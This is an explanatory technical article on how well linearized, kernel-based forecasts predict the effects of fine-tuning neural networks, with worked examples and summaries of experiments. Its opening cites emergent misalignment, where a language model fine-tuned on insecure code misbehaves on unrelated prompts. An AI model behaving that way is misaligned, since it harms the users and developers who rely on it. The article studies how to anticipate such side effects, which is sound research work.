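# Accuracy of first-order forecasts of fine-tuning when features change

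## What is a first-order forecast of fine-tuning, and how is it scored?

A first-order forecast of fine-tuning is a prediction of how further training will change a neural network. It uses gradients at one set of weights and treats the network as linear around them. In fine-tuning, developers take a network already trained on a large, general dataset and train it further on a smaller, specific one to teach it a task or style. The same weight changes can also shift its answers to unrelated prompts. The best-known harmful example is emergent misalignment, in which a language model fine-tuned on narrow bad data, such as insecure code, misbehaves on a wide range of unrelated prompts. Fine-tuning takes time and computing power, and its side effects may surface late, so researchers try to estimate the outcome from the network before training. How accurate their forecasts are depends a lot on how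 success is defined, and published accuracy figures measure at least three different things.

### The vocabulary of training

A neural network is a function f(x; w) that turns an input x into an output using its weights w, which are adjustable numbers, often billions of them. The output is easiest to think of as a single number. For a language model, it might be a logit, which is the raw score for a word before scores are converted into probabilities, or a margin, which is the log-probability of one answer minus that of a competing answer. Pretraining is the long initial training on general data. It produces the pretrained weights w₀, from which fine-tuning starts.

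The loss measures how badly the network does on an example. Its gradient lists its rate of change with respect to each weight, and moving the weights a small step against the gradient lowers the loss. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) repeats this step, each time using the gradient from one example or a small batch. The learning rate η sets the size of each step, and an epoch is one pass through the training set. Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient and uses them to scale that weight's step. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training small low-rank additions to the original weight matrices, which stay fixed.

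### From the gradient to a one-step formula

Near the pretrained weights, any smooth network is approximately linear in its weights:

f(x; w) ≈ f(x; w₀) + ∇f(x; w₀) · (w − w₀)

A first-order forecast is the first-order Taylor expansion of the network's output in its weights. It uses the gradient of the output, not of the loss, and the literature often calls this gradient the features of the input x. The expansion is linear in the weights, but as a function of x it can be as complicated as the network itself.

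Now take a training example A and some other input B, and ask how one SGD step on A moves the output on B. The step changes the weights by −η times the gradient of the loss at A. By the chain rule that gradient is the product of two things: ℓ′(A), the derivative of the loss with respect to the output at A, and ∇f(A; w₀), the features of A. Putting this weight change into the expansion for B gives

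f(B; w₁) − f(B; w₀) ≈ −η · K(B, A) · ℓ′(A), where K(B, A) = ∇f(B; w₀) · ∇f(A; w₀).

The inner product K is the empirical neural tangent kernel, or eNTK. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2023) gives the same derivation for pretrained language models. Suppose a yes-or-no classifier assigns a probability of 0.4 to the right answer on A. Under the standard logarithmic loss, ℓ′(A) is 0.4 − 1 = −0.6. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a kernel entry of 200, the step on A raises the output on B by about 0.12. A kernel entry of −200 would lower the output by the same amount, and an entry of zero would leave it unchanged. The formula doesn't depend on whether B belongs to the task the developer had in mind, so it applies to side effects as well as intended effects.

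*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) illustrates this with handwritten digits. One training step on an image of a 4 raised the probability of the label "4" on that image and also on an image of a 9. The same step changed almost nothing on an image of a 0. The network's gradients for the 4 and the 9 are similar, so the kernel entry between them is large.

The terms that the formula drops grow with the square of the learning rate, provided the gradients stay bounded. Halving the learning rate therefore cuts the error of a single step to about a quarter. Ren argues that the first-order part dominates over one step or a short stretch of training, and grants that the higher-order terms can matter over a long run. Real fine-tuning has hundreds or thousands of steps, and for these the changes add up:

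f(B; w_T) − f(B; w₀) ≈ −η Σₜ Kₜ(B, Aₜ) · ℓ′ₜ(Aₜ)

Two things in this sum vary with the step t. The loss derivative ℓ′ shrinks as the network learns its examples, and the kernel K changes if the features do, which happens when the network's internal representations change. Malladi and colleagues define kernel behaviour, also known as the lazy regime, as training in which the expansion approximates the change at each step well and the features stay close to their starting values. Adam needs a different kernel because it rescales each weight's step. They derive one for early training, when Adam behaves roughly as if it used only the signs of the gradient. This kernel pairs the features of B with the signs of the features of A.

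### Three ways to make the forecast

The simplest first-order forecast is the one-step gradient product. It holds both the kernel and the loss derivative at their starting values, so it needs only a gradient for the training data, a gradient for the behaviour of interest, and their inner product. If the first training update has a positive inner product with the gradient of a margin, the margin will rise, at least at first. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) applies this to emergent misalignment by comparing the first step on insecure code with the direction in weight space that raises a chosen margin fastest. The paper limits its first-order claim to that first step, which is appropriate because the product does not account for what happens once the model has begun to fit its data.

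Kernel regression with the eNTK goes further. It keeps the kernel fixed at the pretrained weights but lets the loss derivatives run their course, as though training the linear expansion in place of the network. For squared-error loss and training to convergence the answer has a closed form:

f(B) ≈ f(B; w₀) + K(B, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ (Y − f(X; w₀))

Here X stands for all the training inputs and Y for their targets. With a single training example A, the predicted change in the output on B is the gap between target and output at A, multiplied by the ratio K(B, A)/K(A, A). If the gap is 2 and the ratio is a quarter, the predicted change is 0.5. With many examples, the inverse matrix accounts for their overlap, so that two near-copies of one example do not count twice. *Helpful or Harmful Data?* (2024) uses a version without the starting outputs as a stand-in for fine-tuning that takes less compute.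 *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig et al., 2026) adds a penalty on the size of the solution, and a weaker penalty corresponds loosely to more training steps.

An influence function takes the derivative with respect to the data. Each training example has a weight of one in the loss, and its influence is the rate at which the trained model's output would change if that weight changed very slightly. Removing the example lowers its weight from one to zero, so the first-order estimate of the effect is minus its influence, and the estimate for a group is the sum over its members. The classical formula is again a product of two gradients, now with the inverse of a matrix of second derivatives of the loss between them. Most applications evaluate it at the model's weights after training, which is too late to predict that run. The estimate instead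 applies to hypothetical runs on slightly different data.

### Three questions about accuracy

Someone who already has the final weights w_T can put them into the expansion and compare the result with the real output. The difference is the linearization error. It measures how close to linear the network was over the distance that training covered, not whether anyone could have predicted where training would go. *Dynamics Reveals Structure* (2026) does this kind of check on a single step. Using 100 factual statements and the language model Qwen3-4B-Instruct, it moves the weights of one layer a known distance along the gradient of the target word's logit, so the predicted change is that distance times the length of the gradient. Predicted and actual changes agreed, with slopes near one, up to a step size of 0.01, but diverged for very large updates. This is a favourable case, because the weights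 move along the gradient of the same logit whose change is measured.

*Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (Zhang, Duan and Zhang, 2026) reports the relative error of its expansion in four settings, ranging from 0.43% in a reinforcement-learning benchmark to 2.40% in modular arithmetic. Whether such errors are small depends largely on the denominator. If an output moves from 10 to 10.2 and the expansion misses by 0.1, the error is 1% of the output but half of the change.

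A forecaster does not have w_T. Any prediction that works through the linear expansion has to supply its own guess ŵ at where training will end, and the gap between prediction and outcome, the forecast error, then splits exactly into two parts:

forecast error = linearization error + ∇f(B; w₀) · (w_T − ŵ)

The last term is the error from predicting the wrong final weights. It can be large even where the network is perfectly linear, for instance because the forecaster assumed too few steps. The terms can also cancel, so a forecast can be accurate even when individual terms are large. One theorem of Rahimi Afzal and colleagues bounds the distance between the fine-tuned network and a linear copy that trains separately and reaches its own final weights. Although the paper's title uses the word "linearization", that distance is a forecast error in this sense, because one can train the copy without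 fine-tuning the network itself. The bound assumes squared-error loss and a penalty that keeps the weights near their pretrained values, and it loosens as training goes on.

*When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?* (2026) shows that the two kinds of error can differ widely. The paper studies LoRA fine-tuning with SGD and tracks the margin between the correct answer and the strongest wrong answer on facts that a model should retain. Across six checkpoints with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, a first-order model predicted how these margins respond to held-out weight perturbations with correlations of 0.974 to 0.998. But five predictions of forgetting based on the same first-order model failed on new data.

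The remaining question is whether a score predicts the effect of changing the data, which is measured by comparing runs. Zhang and colleagues define the leave-one-out effect of a training task as the model's result after training on all tasks minus its result after training without that task, so measuring it for K tasks takes K + 1 runs. In a small classification problem where the first-order approximation held, influence functions correlated with leave-one-out effects at 0.97. A method that predicts these effects well may not help with the other two questions. Suppose that fine-tuning on any half of a dataset lowers some safety margin by about 3 units, with small differences depending on the half. A method that predicts those differences will score well even if it doesn't predict the 3-unit drop common to all the runs.

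### The yardsticks

Four measures of forecast accuracy are common. Pearson correlation measures how close predicted and actual changes come to lying on a straight line. Spearman correlation measures only how well their rank orders match. Sign agreement is the share of cases in which the forecast gets the direction of the change right. Absolute error is the size of the difference between the predicted and actual change, in the output's units.

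These can disagree completely. In a hypothetical example, there are five candidate datasets for fine-tuning and one prompt on which the model's current margin in favor of a safe answer is 3. The table shows how much training on each dataset changes that margin, along with two forecasts of the change. One forecast is the true change divided by ten, and the other is the true change plus 3.

| Dataset | Actual change | Shrunken forecast | Shifted forecast |
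|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5.0 | −0.50 | −2.0 |
| 2 | −2.0 | −0.20 | 1.0 |
| 3 | −1.0 | −0.10 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 5.5 |
| Spearman and Pearson correlation | | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Sign agreement | | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Mean absolute error | | 1.98 | 3.0 |

Both forecasts rank the datasets perfectly, so either could be used to decide which dataset to inspect first. But always predicting no change would give a mean absolute error of 2.2, which is only slightly worse than the shrunken forecast's error and better than the shifted forecast's. Only dataset 1 flips the model to the unsafe answer, taking the margin from 3 to −2. Neither forecast predicts this flip, since they put the final margin at 2.5 and 1.0.

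Real forecasts can behave like the shrunken column, ranking effects well but underestimating their size. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, removed coherent groups of between 0.25% and 25% of the training data from logistic regression models and retrained after each removal, using 1,700 groups for each of five datasets. Influence functions ranked the groups very well, with Spearman correlations of 0.89 to 0.99. The absolute and relative errors could still be large, and in most settings the predictions had the right sign but underestimated the true effect. Koh and colleagues also constructed cases where this pattern fails, so the good ranking depends partly on the data. Logistic regression is also easier to forecast than a neural network because it has no internal features that can change.

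The standard measure for data-change predictions is the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) introduced for comparing attribution methods (methods that score each training example by its importance to an output). To compute it, one draws many random subsets of the training set, all of one size, trains a model on each, and records each model's output on a test input. The predicted output for each subset is the sum of its examples' scores. The LDS is the Spearman correlation between the predicted and actual outputs, averaged over test inputs. According to Park and colleagues, 100 to 500 retrained models are enough to estimate it in practice. The subset size also matters, because an LDS can come from leaving out 1% of the data, a small perturbation that suits a first-order method, or from leaving out half, which is a much harsher test.

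Training noise lowers the LDS. Two runs on the same subset differ because of random initialization or data order, and no attribution method can predict that difference. In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) derive the effect for the Pearson version of the score. When R runs are averaged per subset, noise divides the true correlation by √(1 + λ/R), where λ is the variance due to noise relative to the variance due to the data. They estimate λ at 3.43 for a small image classifier on the CIFAR-10 dataset, so a perfect method would score only about 0.47 with one run per subset and 0.77 with five. For the language model BERT on a sentence-pair task, λ is 0.19 and a perfect method would score about 0.92 with one run. An LDS of 0.4 may therefore be close to the maximum in one experiment and poor in another. The choice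 between Pearson and Spearman matters much less; Vary and colleagues found differences of at most about 0.02 over 220 settings.

Adding up scores also misses interactions between groups of training data. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (Heidari, Arefin and colleagues, 2026) describes two pairs of groups, where a model needs one group from each pair. By symmetry, all four groups get the same score, so the predicted result is the same for any two groups, although four of the six possible choices succeed and two fail. In a retraining experiment with eight groups, one of the paper's nonlinear predictors had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the real outcomes when it predicted each subset directly, but only 0.39 when it was reduced to one score per group.

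The LDS, like any rank correlation, also does not measure whether predictions are the right size. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) plots the predictions of two established attribution methods against true test losses. The predictions were not of the right order of magnitude and had to be rescaled to fit on the same axes, which does not change any LDS.

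## Why does the forecast lose accuracy when features change?

A forecast is likely to make predictions of the wrong size if it holds fixed something that training changes. The one-step gradient product holds both the loss derivatives and the kernel fixed, while kernel regression holds only the kernel fixed.

### What each forecast leaves out

The algebra is simplest for gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Training time t then stands for the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, and the output on an input B changes at the rate

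df(B)/dt = −Σ_A K_t(B, A) · ℓ′_t(A)

where the sum runs over the training examples. This equation is exact for any smooth network, as long as K_t and ℓ′_t are the current values. The one-step forecast puts in the starting values of both and so predicts a straight line in t. To see what it misses, take a single training example A and differentiate once more:

d²f(B)/dt² = K(B, A) · K(A, A) · ℓ″ · ℓ′ + (ℓ′)² · [∇f(A)ᵀ H_B ∇f(A) + ∇f(B)ᵀ H_A ∇f(A)]

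Here ℓ″ is the second derivative of the loss with respect to the output on A, and H_A and H_B are the matrices of second derivatives of the two outputs with respect to the weights. The leading error of the one-step forecast is the right-hand side multiplied by t²/2.

The part with ℓ″ comes from holding the loss derivative fixed. In training, this derivative shrinks as the output on A approaches its target, which makes the weight updates smaller. For the usual convex losses, this part always has the opposite sign to the predicted change, so on its own it makes the one-step forecast too large. The part in square brackets comes from holding the kernel fixed. It can have either sign, and it is the leading error of the kernel forecast, which already accounts for the shrinking loss derivative.

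The bracketed part depends on the square of ℓ′, while the predicted change depends on ℓ′ itself. If the network starts half as far from its target, the predicted change halves but the leading kernel error falls to a quarter. The bracketed part can also be nonzero when K(B, A) is zero, so training can change an output even when the first-order forecast is no change.

The kernel's rate of change involves products of three inputs' derivatives, and these products change too. *Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks and Neural Tangent Hierarchy* (2019) describes this for fully connected networks with an infinite chain of equations, in which each quantity's rate of change depends on the next quantity. Treating the kernel as fixed is the crudest way to cut off this chain. The paper proves that, under conditions on the network's width and the dataset, a chain cut off at a finite level can approximate the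 kernel's change as closely as desired.

### Step size, number of steps and repeated epochs

Because t is the learning rate times the number of steps, doubling either one roughly quadruples the one-step forecast's error early in training. Lowering the learning rate does not reduce this error if the developer trains for proportionally more steps. Finite steps also add error because the output changes nonlinearly even within a step.

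The one-step forecast is especially inaccurate over repeated epochs because it freezes the loss derivative. Suppose the network is linear, there is one training example, and each step closes a tenth of the remaining gap to the target. The forecast predicts that ten passes will close the whole gap and that thirty will move the output three times that distance. Ten passes actually close 65% of the gap, and thirty close 96%. The kernel forecast is exact here because the features don't change.

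A forecast that holds the loss derivative fixed is a straight line, so it also misses changes of direction. Ren found that a classifier's predictions on hard training examples can follow a zigzag path, and traced the pattern mainly to the changing gap between prediction and target. In the same thesis's experiments with handwritten digits, the kernel entries stayed fairly stable relative to one another. A forecast with a fixed kernel can produce a zigzag if its loss derivatives are allowed to change.

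The kernel forecast's error accumulates from the kernel's drift multiplied by the current loss derivatives, so drift adds little error once the network has fit its data. Training for more epochs reduces the forecast's accuracy mainly when the loss derivatives stay large, or when the features change a lot before the fit is complete.

### A network with two weights

A network with two weights, u and v, shows all of these errors. Its output is f = u·v, both weights start at 1, and it is trained by gradient flow on the loss ½(f − 3)², so the target is 3. Products of weights are common in real networks, and LoRA trains a product of two small matrices.

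At the start, the features are (v, u) = (1, 1), the kernel u² + v² is 2, and the linear model is 1 + (u − 1) + (v − 1). The linear model reaches 3 when u + v = 4. The two weights start equal and have equal gradients, so the forecast is u = v = 2. In the real network the weights also stay equal, but training stops when u·v = 3, at u = v = √3 ≈ 1.732. By then the kernel has tripled from 2 to 6. If the weights did reach the forecast value of 2, the network's output would be 4.

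At time t, the real output is 3/(1 + 2e^(−6t)), the kernel forecast is 3 − 2e^(−2t), and the one-step forecast is 1 + 4t.

| Training time t | Actual output | Kernel forecast | One-step forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.36 | 1.40 |
| 0.5 | 2.73 | 2.26 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 2.99 | 2.73 | 5.00 |
| 2 | 3.00 | 2.96 | 9.00 |

The kernel forecast is too slow throughout, because the real kernel grows and speeds up learning. At t = 0.1, the cruder one-step forecast is closer because its two errors partly cancel. It ignores the kernel's growth, which makes it too low, and the shrinking of the loss derivative, which makes it too high. By t = 1, these errors no longer cancel and the one-step forecast is useless.

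The example also has two untrained outputs, g = u and h = (u − 1)(v − 1). The output h represents a behaviour that appears only once both weights have changed. The table compares the kernel forecast for the end of training with the outcome. It splits the forecast error (outcome minus forecast) into the linearization error and the error from predicting the wrong final weights.

| Output | Forecast change | Actual change | Linearization error | Error from wrong final weights |
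|---|---|---|---|---|
| f = u·v (trained) | 2 | 2 | 0.536 | −0.536 |
| g = u | 1 | 0.732 | 0 | −0.268 |
| h = (u − 1)(v − 1) | 0 | 0.536 | 0.536 | 0 |

The forecast for f is perfect only because two errors cancel. The linear model underestimates how much the output changes per unit of weight movement, so it overestimates how far the weights move. That overestimate also makes the forecast for g 37% too high. Because g is linear in the weights, it has no linearization error, and a check using the network's final weights would miss the problem.

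The forecast misses h completely because the gradient of h at the start is (v − 1, u − 1) = (0, 0). Any first-order method that uses only the starting gradients therefore predicts zero for h, however long training runs. But h ends at 0.536, which is over a quarter of the change in the trained output. Curvature can likewise move real training in directions that matter for safety.

Forecasting f correctly on the training data is also weak evidence that the forecast is accurate elsewhere. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if the kernel matrix over the training examples is positive definite, some change to the weights can correct any combination of training errors. The linear model can then fit all the training targets. If the real network fits them too, the two can disagree only on other inputs, which is where side effects occur.

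### When theory expects small errors

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, derive a criterion for the lazy regime. All smooth models stay close to their linear expansion at first, so what makes a run lazy is that the agreement lasts until training stops. The criterion compares how fast the loss falls with how fast the gradient of the output changes. For squared loss, training is lazy if

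κ = (starting distance from the target) × (size of the second derivative) / (size of the gradient)²

is much smaller than 1. In the two-weight network the distance is 2, the second derivative has size 1 and the squared gradient is 2, so κ = 1 and the theory promises nothing. A small κ is sufficient but not necessary, and a run can still turn out lazy when κ is large.

κ can be made small by choosing a task that the network has nearly solved. If the target in the example is 1.1 instead of 3, κ drops to 0.05. The forecast rise in g is then 0.05 and the actual rise is 0.0488, an error of about 2%. h reaches only 0.002. Pretraining often leaves a network close to the right answers, which is the main theoretical reason to expect fine-tuning to be easier to forecast than training from scratch. Malladi and colleagues build on the same idea in a theorem about fine-tuning with prompts.

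The scale of the weights has a similar effect. If both weights start at 10, the output is 100, and a target of 102 is again a distance of 2 away. But the gradient is ten times larger, and κ is 0.01. Each weight needs to rise by only 0.0995, and the forecast is 0.1. The features barely change because the weights move little relative to their size.

Width can cause lazy training unintentionally, because in a very wide network tiny changes to many weights add up to a large change in output. For a two-layer network with m hidden units, random starting weights and an output divided by √m, Chizat and colleagues show that the expected κ shrinks at least as fast as 1/√m, so a network 100 times wider has a bound ten times smaller. If the output is divided by m instead, the bound does not shrink and the features can keep moving at any width, so a large parameter count doesn't guarantee lazy training.

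These classical results assume random starting weights, but fine-tuning starts from pretrained weights. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) extends the width argument to this case and proves that the kernel stays stable for a class of networks that includes transformer decoders, if the width and hidden dimension are large enough. This supports using kernel forecasts in principle, but it doesn't establish whether a particular 8-billion-parameter model is wide enough for a particular dataset.

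The guarantees weaken as the number of training steps grows. For squared loss, Chizat and colleagues bound the gap between the network and its separately trained linear copy. The bound is roughly the starting distance from the target times κ times the square of the number of iterations, each taken at about the largest stable step size. Even with κ at 0.0001, the bound equals the starting distance after 100 iterations. This is a worst case, and the real gap may be far smaller. They also prove bounds that hold however long training runs, under stronger conditions on the loss and the starting gradients.

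In the feature-learning regime, which lies outside the lazy regime, training reorganizes the network's internal representations. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) explains that a fixed kernel cannot capture this reorganization. Much of deep learning's success seems to depend on it. When Chizat and colleagues forced widened image classifiers to train lazily on the CIFAR-10 dataset, test accuracy was 61.7% for a VGG-11 network and 56.7% for a ResNet, compared with 89.7% and 91.0% for the standard versions. However, these networks started from random weights, while a fine-tuned network starts with features learned during pretraining.

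### How far features move in practice

Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, tracked the kernel in image classifiers trained from scratch. It changed rapidly for the first two or three epochs, then drifted at a slower, steady rate. They also trained networks normally for a while, linearized them and continued training the linear model. When they linearized after three or four epochs, the final error was at most a third of what it was when they linearized at the random start. If they waited until 30 to 90 of the usual 200 epochs had passed, the linear model did about as well as full training.

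Fort and colleagues then replaced the rest of normal training with training at a very low learning rate. The real network still beat its linear copy when they linearized in the first few epochs, so large steps were not the only cause of the gap. The forecast also fails in the two-weight example, where the steps are infinitely small.

More recently, *Nonparametric Teaching of Attention Learners* (2026) reports a similar pattern. The paper tracks a vision transformer's kernel on ten inputs over 800 epochs and measures its distance from a fixed reference kernel. The distance falls sharply in the first 50 epochs and then stays near zero. The paper takes this as support for kernel theory, and the result does support the theory for the later part of training. But it gives less support to forecasts that use only the starting kernel, because the kernel moves away from its starting point before it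 settles.

In an early study of fine-tuned language models, Malladi and colleagues compared the kernel of RoBERTa-base (125 million parameters) before and after fine-tuning on small datasets. They averaged the relative change over the kernel's entries. On SST-2, a task of classifying film reviews as positive or negative, the average change was 0.39 with 16 training examples per class and 0.66 with 64. On TREC, a task of sorting questions by type, it was 2.87 with 16 and 9.63 with 64, and the result with 64 varied enormously between runs. In six of the eight single-sentence tasks, the change was greater with the larger dataset, where training ran for up to four times as many steps.

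Malladi and colleagues count features as fixed when the average change is below 2, a threshold they chose by hand. This is generous, since a kernel that triples, as in the two-weight network, has a relative change of exactly 2. In one case, the kernel solved a news-classification task but fine-tuning with Adam did not show kernel behaviour. They suspect this was because the best-performing run used a larger learning rate than the task needed and had more complex dynamics.

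The movement is also systematic. *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) reports an experiment that fine-tuned BERT-small, a small language model, on 1,024 film reviews at several learning rates. Kernel-target alignment, which measures how well the kernel's similarities match the labels, rose during training. If the features shift toward the task, the task's own kernel entries may grow faster than the entries that link it to other outputs. This happens in the two-weight network, where the kernel entry for f triples while the entry between f and g grows only from 1 to 1.73, which is why the forecast for g is too high.

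In the theory of Rahimi Afzal and colleagues, the bound on how far the weights move levels off over time if a penalty holds them near their pretrained values, and grows without limit if there is no penalty. In their experiments with LoRA on RoBERTa-base, the distance the weights moved on SST-2 rose from 0.29 under the strongest penalty to 2.52 with no penalty. The gap between the network's outputs and those of the linear model rose from 1.71 to 3.40 as they weakened the penalty, then fell to 2.79 when they removed it. Distance from the pretrained weights is therefore only a rough guide to the size of the error. The strongest penalty also reduced the model's accuracy on SST-2, to 89.3% from a best of 93.0%.

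The most reassuring recent measurements come from *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which compares the starting kernel with the kernel after each epoch by cosine similarity, treating each matrix as one long vector. A cosine of 1 means the two kernels are identical up to a scale factor. Across four language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, the similarity was usually above 0.99 over ten epochs. It was lower when all the weights were trained than with LoRA, but never below 0.985. In one 50-epoch test with LoRA, it stayed near 0.998 at reasonable learning rates. On medical question answering, it declined slowly with repeated epochs, from 0.9991 to 0.9938 in Llama3-8B-Instruct.

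Cosine similarity ignores scale, so a kernel that triples uniformly still scores 1. This doesn't affect kernel regression run to convergence under squared loss, because the scale factor cancels. But a forecast for a fixed number of steps would be too small early in training. Wang and colleagues correct for scale by rescaling time, and prove that training then follows the starting kernel plus a leftover term. For a cosine of 0.99, their bound limits this term to about 14% of the product of the overall sizes of the kernel and the loss derivatives.

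A side effect may depend on kernel entries that are too small to have much effect on the cosine between the old and new kernel matrices. Suppose K(A, A) is 100 for a training example A, K(B, B) is 1 for an unrelated prompt B, and K(B, A) is 5. If training changed K(B, A) to −5, the effect of A on B would change sign, but the cosine would still be 0.99. In the two-weight network, the cosine between the kernel matrices for f and g at the start and finish of training is 0.95, but the forecast for g is off by 37%. Wang and colleagues compared training methods using 100 inputs from the financial domain they were training on, so they did not test the kernel entries between that data and unrelated prompts.

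Some theories of safety-relevant side effects nevertheless assume a stable kernel. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) derives how a model's alignment changes during fine-tuning by assuming that the relative structure of the kernel stays roughly constant. The paper cites empirical support from full fine-tuning of base models over limited training lengths, the same setting as its own experiments. The assumption is weaker than a completely frozen kernel, but it still rules out the kind of change that produces h.

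## Does a kernel computed at the pretrained weights match full fine-tuning?

On simple classification tasks with a well-worded prompt, kernel regression at the pretrained weights often comes within a point or two of the accuracy of full fine-tuning. On harder tasks it can fall 10 to 25 points short. Nearly all of this evidence is about accuracy on the trained task, which only loosely tests whether the kernel predicts how a model's outputs will change.

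### Early results on images

Kernel regression can use pretrained weights instead of the random starting weights of the classical theory. Wei, Hu and Steinhardt tried this on image recognition in *More than a Toy* (2022). According to Malladi and colleagues, the kernel's accuracy came within 6 percentage points of fine-tuning on several tasks.

Other researchers trained the linear expansion instead of the network, which is called linearized fine-tuning. Mu, Liang and Li built a linear model that combined a network's activations with its gradient features. Deshpande and colleagues used a linear approximation to score which pretrained model in a collection would best suit a task. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues object that these researchers did not measure how closely real fine-tuning follows the linear approximation, but assumed that it would hold because the weights would stay near their pretrained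 values.

### Turning a task into a fill-in-the-blank question

Malladi and colleagues ran the original test on language models, using RoBERTa-base, which was pretrained to fill in missing words. Such a model is commonly fine-tuned to classify text in one of two ways. Standard fine-tuning adds a new output layer to the network. Prompt-based fine-tuning adds a phrase with a gap to the input, such as "It was ___." after a film review, and compares the model's scores for "great" and "terrible" in the gap. This second method adds no new weights, and the model's guesses are often sensible even before fine-tuning.

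Their main theorem concerns this second method and applies to tasks they call natural. A task is natural if the loss derivative on each of its examples, before any fine-tuning, shrinks to zero as the pretrained model's width goes to infinity. An infinitely wide model would then already solve the task. They prove that in this limit, prompt-based fine-tuning on a natural task meets both conditions for kernel behaviour, accurate linearization and fixed features, provided that the outputs stay bounded and training can still change them.

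The formal version divides the real and predicted changes by the largest loss derivative at the start of fine-tuning, so the theorem can't hold merely because a nearly perfect model barely changes. The theorem does not cover a new output layer with random weights, because the starting loss derivative would not vanish at any width.

The evidence for the assumption is weak. As a rough check, Malladi and colleagues compared the average size of the loss derivative in RoBERTa-base and the wider RoBERTa-large on nine tasks. It was smaller in RoBERTa-large on four tasks, the same on two and larger on three. RoBERTa-large is also deeper, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of width. Greater width may not bring every architecture closer to kernel behaviour. *Linearized Attention Cannot Enter the Kernel Regime at Any Practical Width* (2026) reports that the distance from kernel theory grows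 with width in a simplified form of attention, the mechanism that transformers use to combine information from different words.

Prompts make a large difference. On SST-2, the film-review task, standard fine-tuning without a prompt reached 79.7% accuracy with 16 examples per class, while its kernel reached 62.3%. Adding the prompt raised these to 89.0% and 88.3%. Malladi and colleagues also tried a prompt that kept the blank but dropped the words "It was". Fine-tuning still reached 88.1%, but the kernel fell to 78.3%. Fine-tuning could make up for the poor prompt by adapting the features, which a fixed kernel cannot do.

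### Kernels for Adam and LoRA

For Adam's early steps, which depend mainly on the signs of the gradient, the linear expansion gives

f(B; w₁) − f(B; w₀) ≈ −η · sign(ℓ′(A)) · [∇f(B; w₀) · sign(∇f(A; w₀))]

The bracketed inner product is the sign-based kernel. It gives a small entry in the gradient of A as much influence as a large one, so a forecast that uses the wrong optimizer's kernel can get the direction of a side effect wrong. Suppose a network has two weights, and the gradient of its output is (10, 0.1) on A and (0.2, −1) on B. The ordinary kernel entry is 2 − 0.1 = 1.9, so an SGD step that raises the output on A also raises the output on B. The sign-based entry is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8, so an Adam step that raises the output on A lowers the output on B.

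The sign-based kernel isn't symmetric (swapping A and B changes its value), which makes it harder to use in regression. Malladi and colleagues tried a special solver, and also a symmetric version that takes the signs of both gradients. On TREC, the question-sorting task, with 64 examples per class, Adam reached 92.6% and the symmetric version 82.0%, but the asymmetric kernel, which is the theoretically correct one, reached only 21.0%. They suspect the solver is the reason when the asymmetric kernel does worse. They also cite a proof by Littwin and Yang (2023) that no kernel can describe Adam in general, for example late in training, when batches are large.

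LoRA needs less adjustment. One of its two low-rank matrices starts with random entries and the other starts at zero, so its initial gradient is a random projection of the full gradient. Random projections approximately preserve inner products if they keep enough dimensions. Malladi and colleagues use this to prove that, for SGD and a large enough LoRA rank, the LoRA kernel is close to the full one. Under these conditions, LoRA shows kernel behaviour if full fine-tuning does, but the theorem doesn't imply that LoRA stays in the kernel regime when full fine-tuning leaves it.

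### Results on 14 tasks

Malladi and colleagues tested eight single-sentence tasks and six sentence-pair tasks. For each task, they drew five training sets with 16 examples per class and five with 64. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on each set and compared its test performance with that of kernel regression fitted to the same examples. They also ran a smaller comparison with 512 examples per class, using SGD and three training sets. The table shows average scores for SGD and its kernel on four tasks. The MRPC task is to decide whether two sentences are paraphrases, and the SNLI task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The MRPC scores are F1, which combines precision and recall, and the rest are accuracies.

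| Task | Before training | 16 per class: fine-tuned / kernel | 64 per class: fine-tuned / kernel | 512 per class: fine-tuned / kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 79.0 | 89.0 / 88.3 | 89.7 / 89.2 | 92.0 / 91.0 |
| MRPC | 41.7 | 73.9 / 73.4 | 82.8 / 79.2 | 89.2 / 80.7 |
| TREC | 27.4 | 80.3 / 56.0 | 93.2 / 77.8 | 97.2 / 88.2 |
| SNLI | 49.8 | 65.7 / 57.8 | 77.3 / 65.5 | 83.9 / 74.6 |

On SST-2, the kernel is nearly as good as fine-tuning at every size. But it achieves only 54% of fine-tuning's improvement on TREC with 16 examples per class, and 57% on SNLI with 64. More data narrows the gap from 24 points to 9 on TREC but widens it from half a point to 8.5 on MRPC.

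Malladi and colleagues conclude that the kernel can consistently solve 12 of the 14 tasks, and that 8 of those 12 consistently show kernel behaviour during fine-tuning. They attribute most of the failures to the prompts. For TREC, the prompt was a blank and a colon, which gives little information about the task. For SNLI, putting "Maybe" between the two sentences often produced ungrammatical text.

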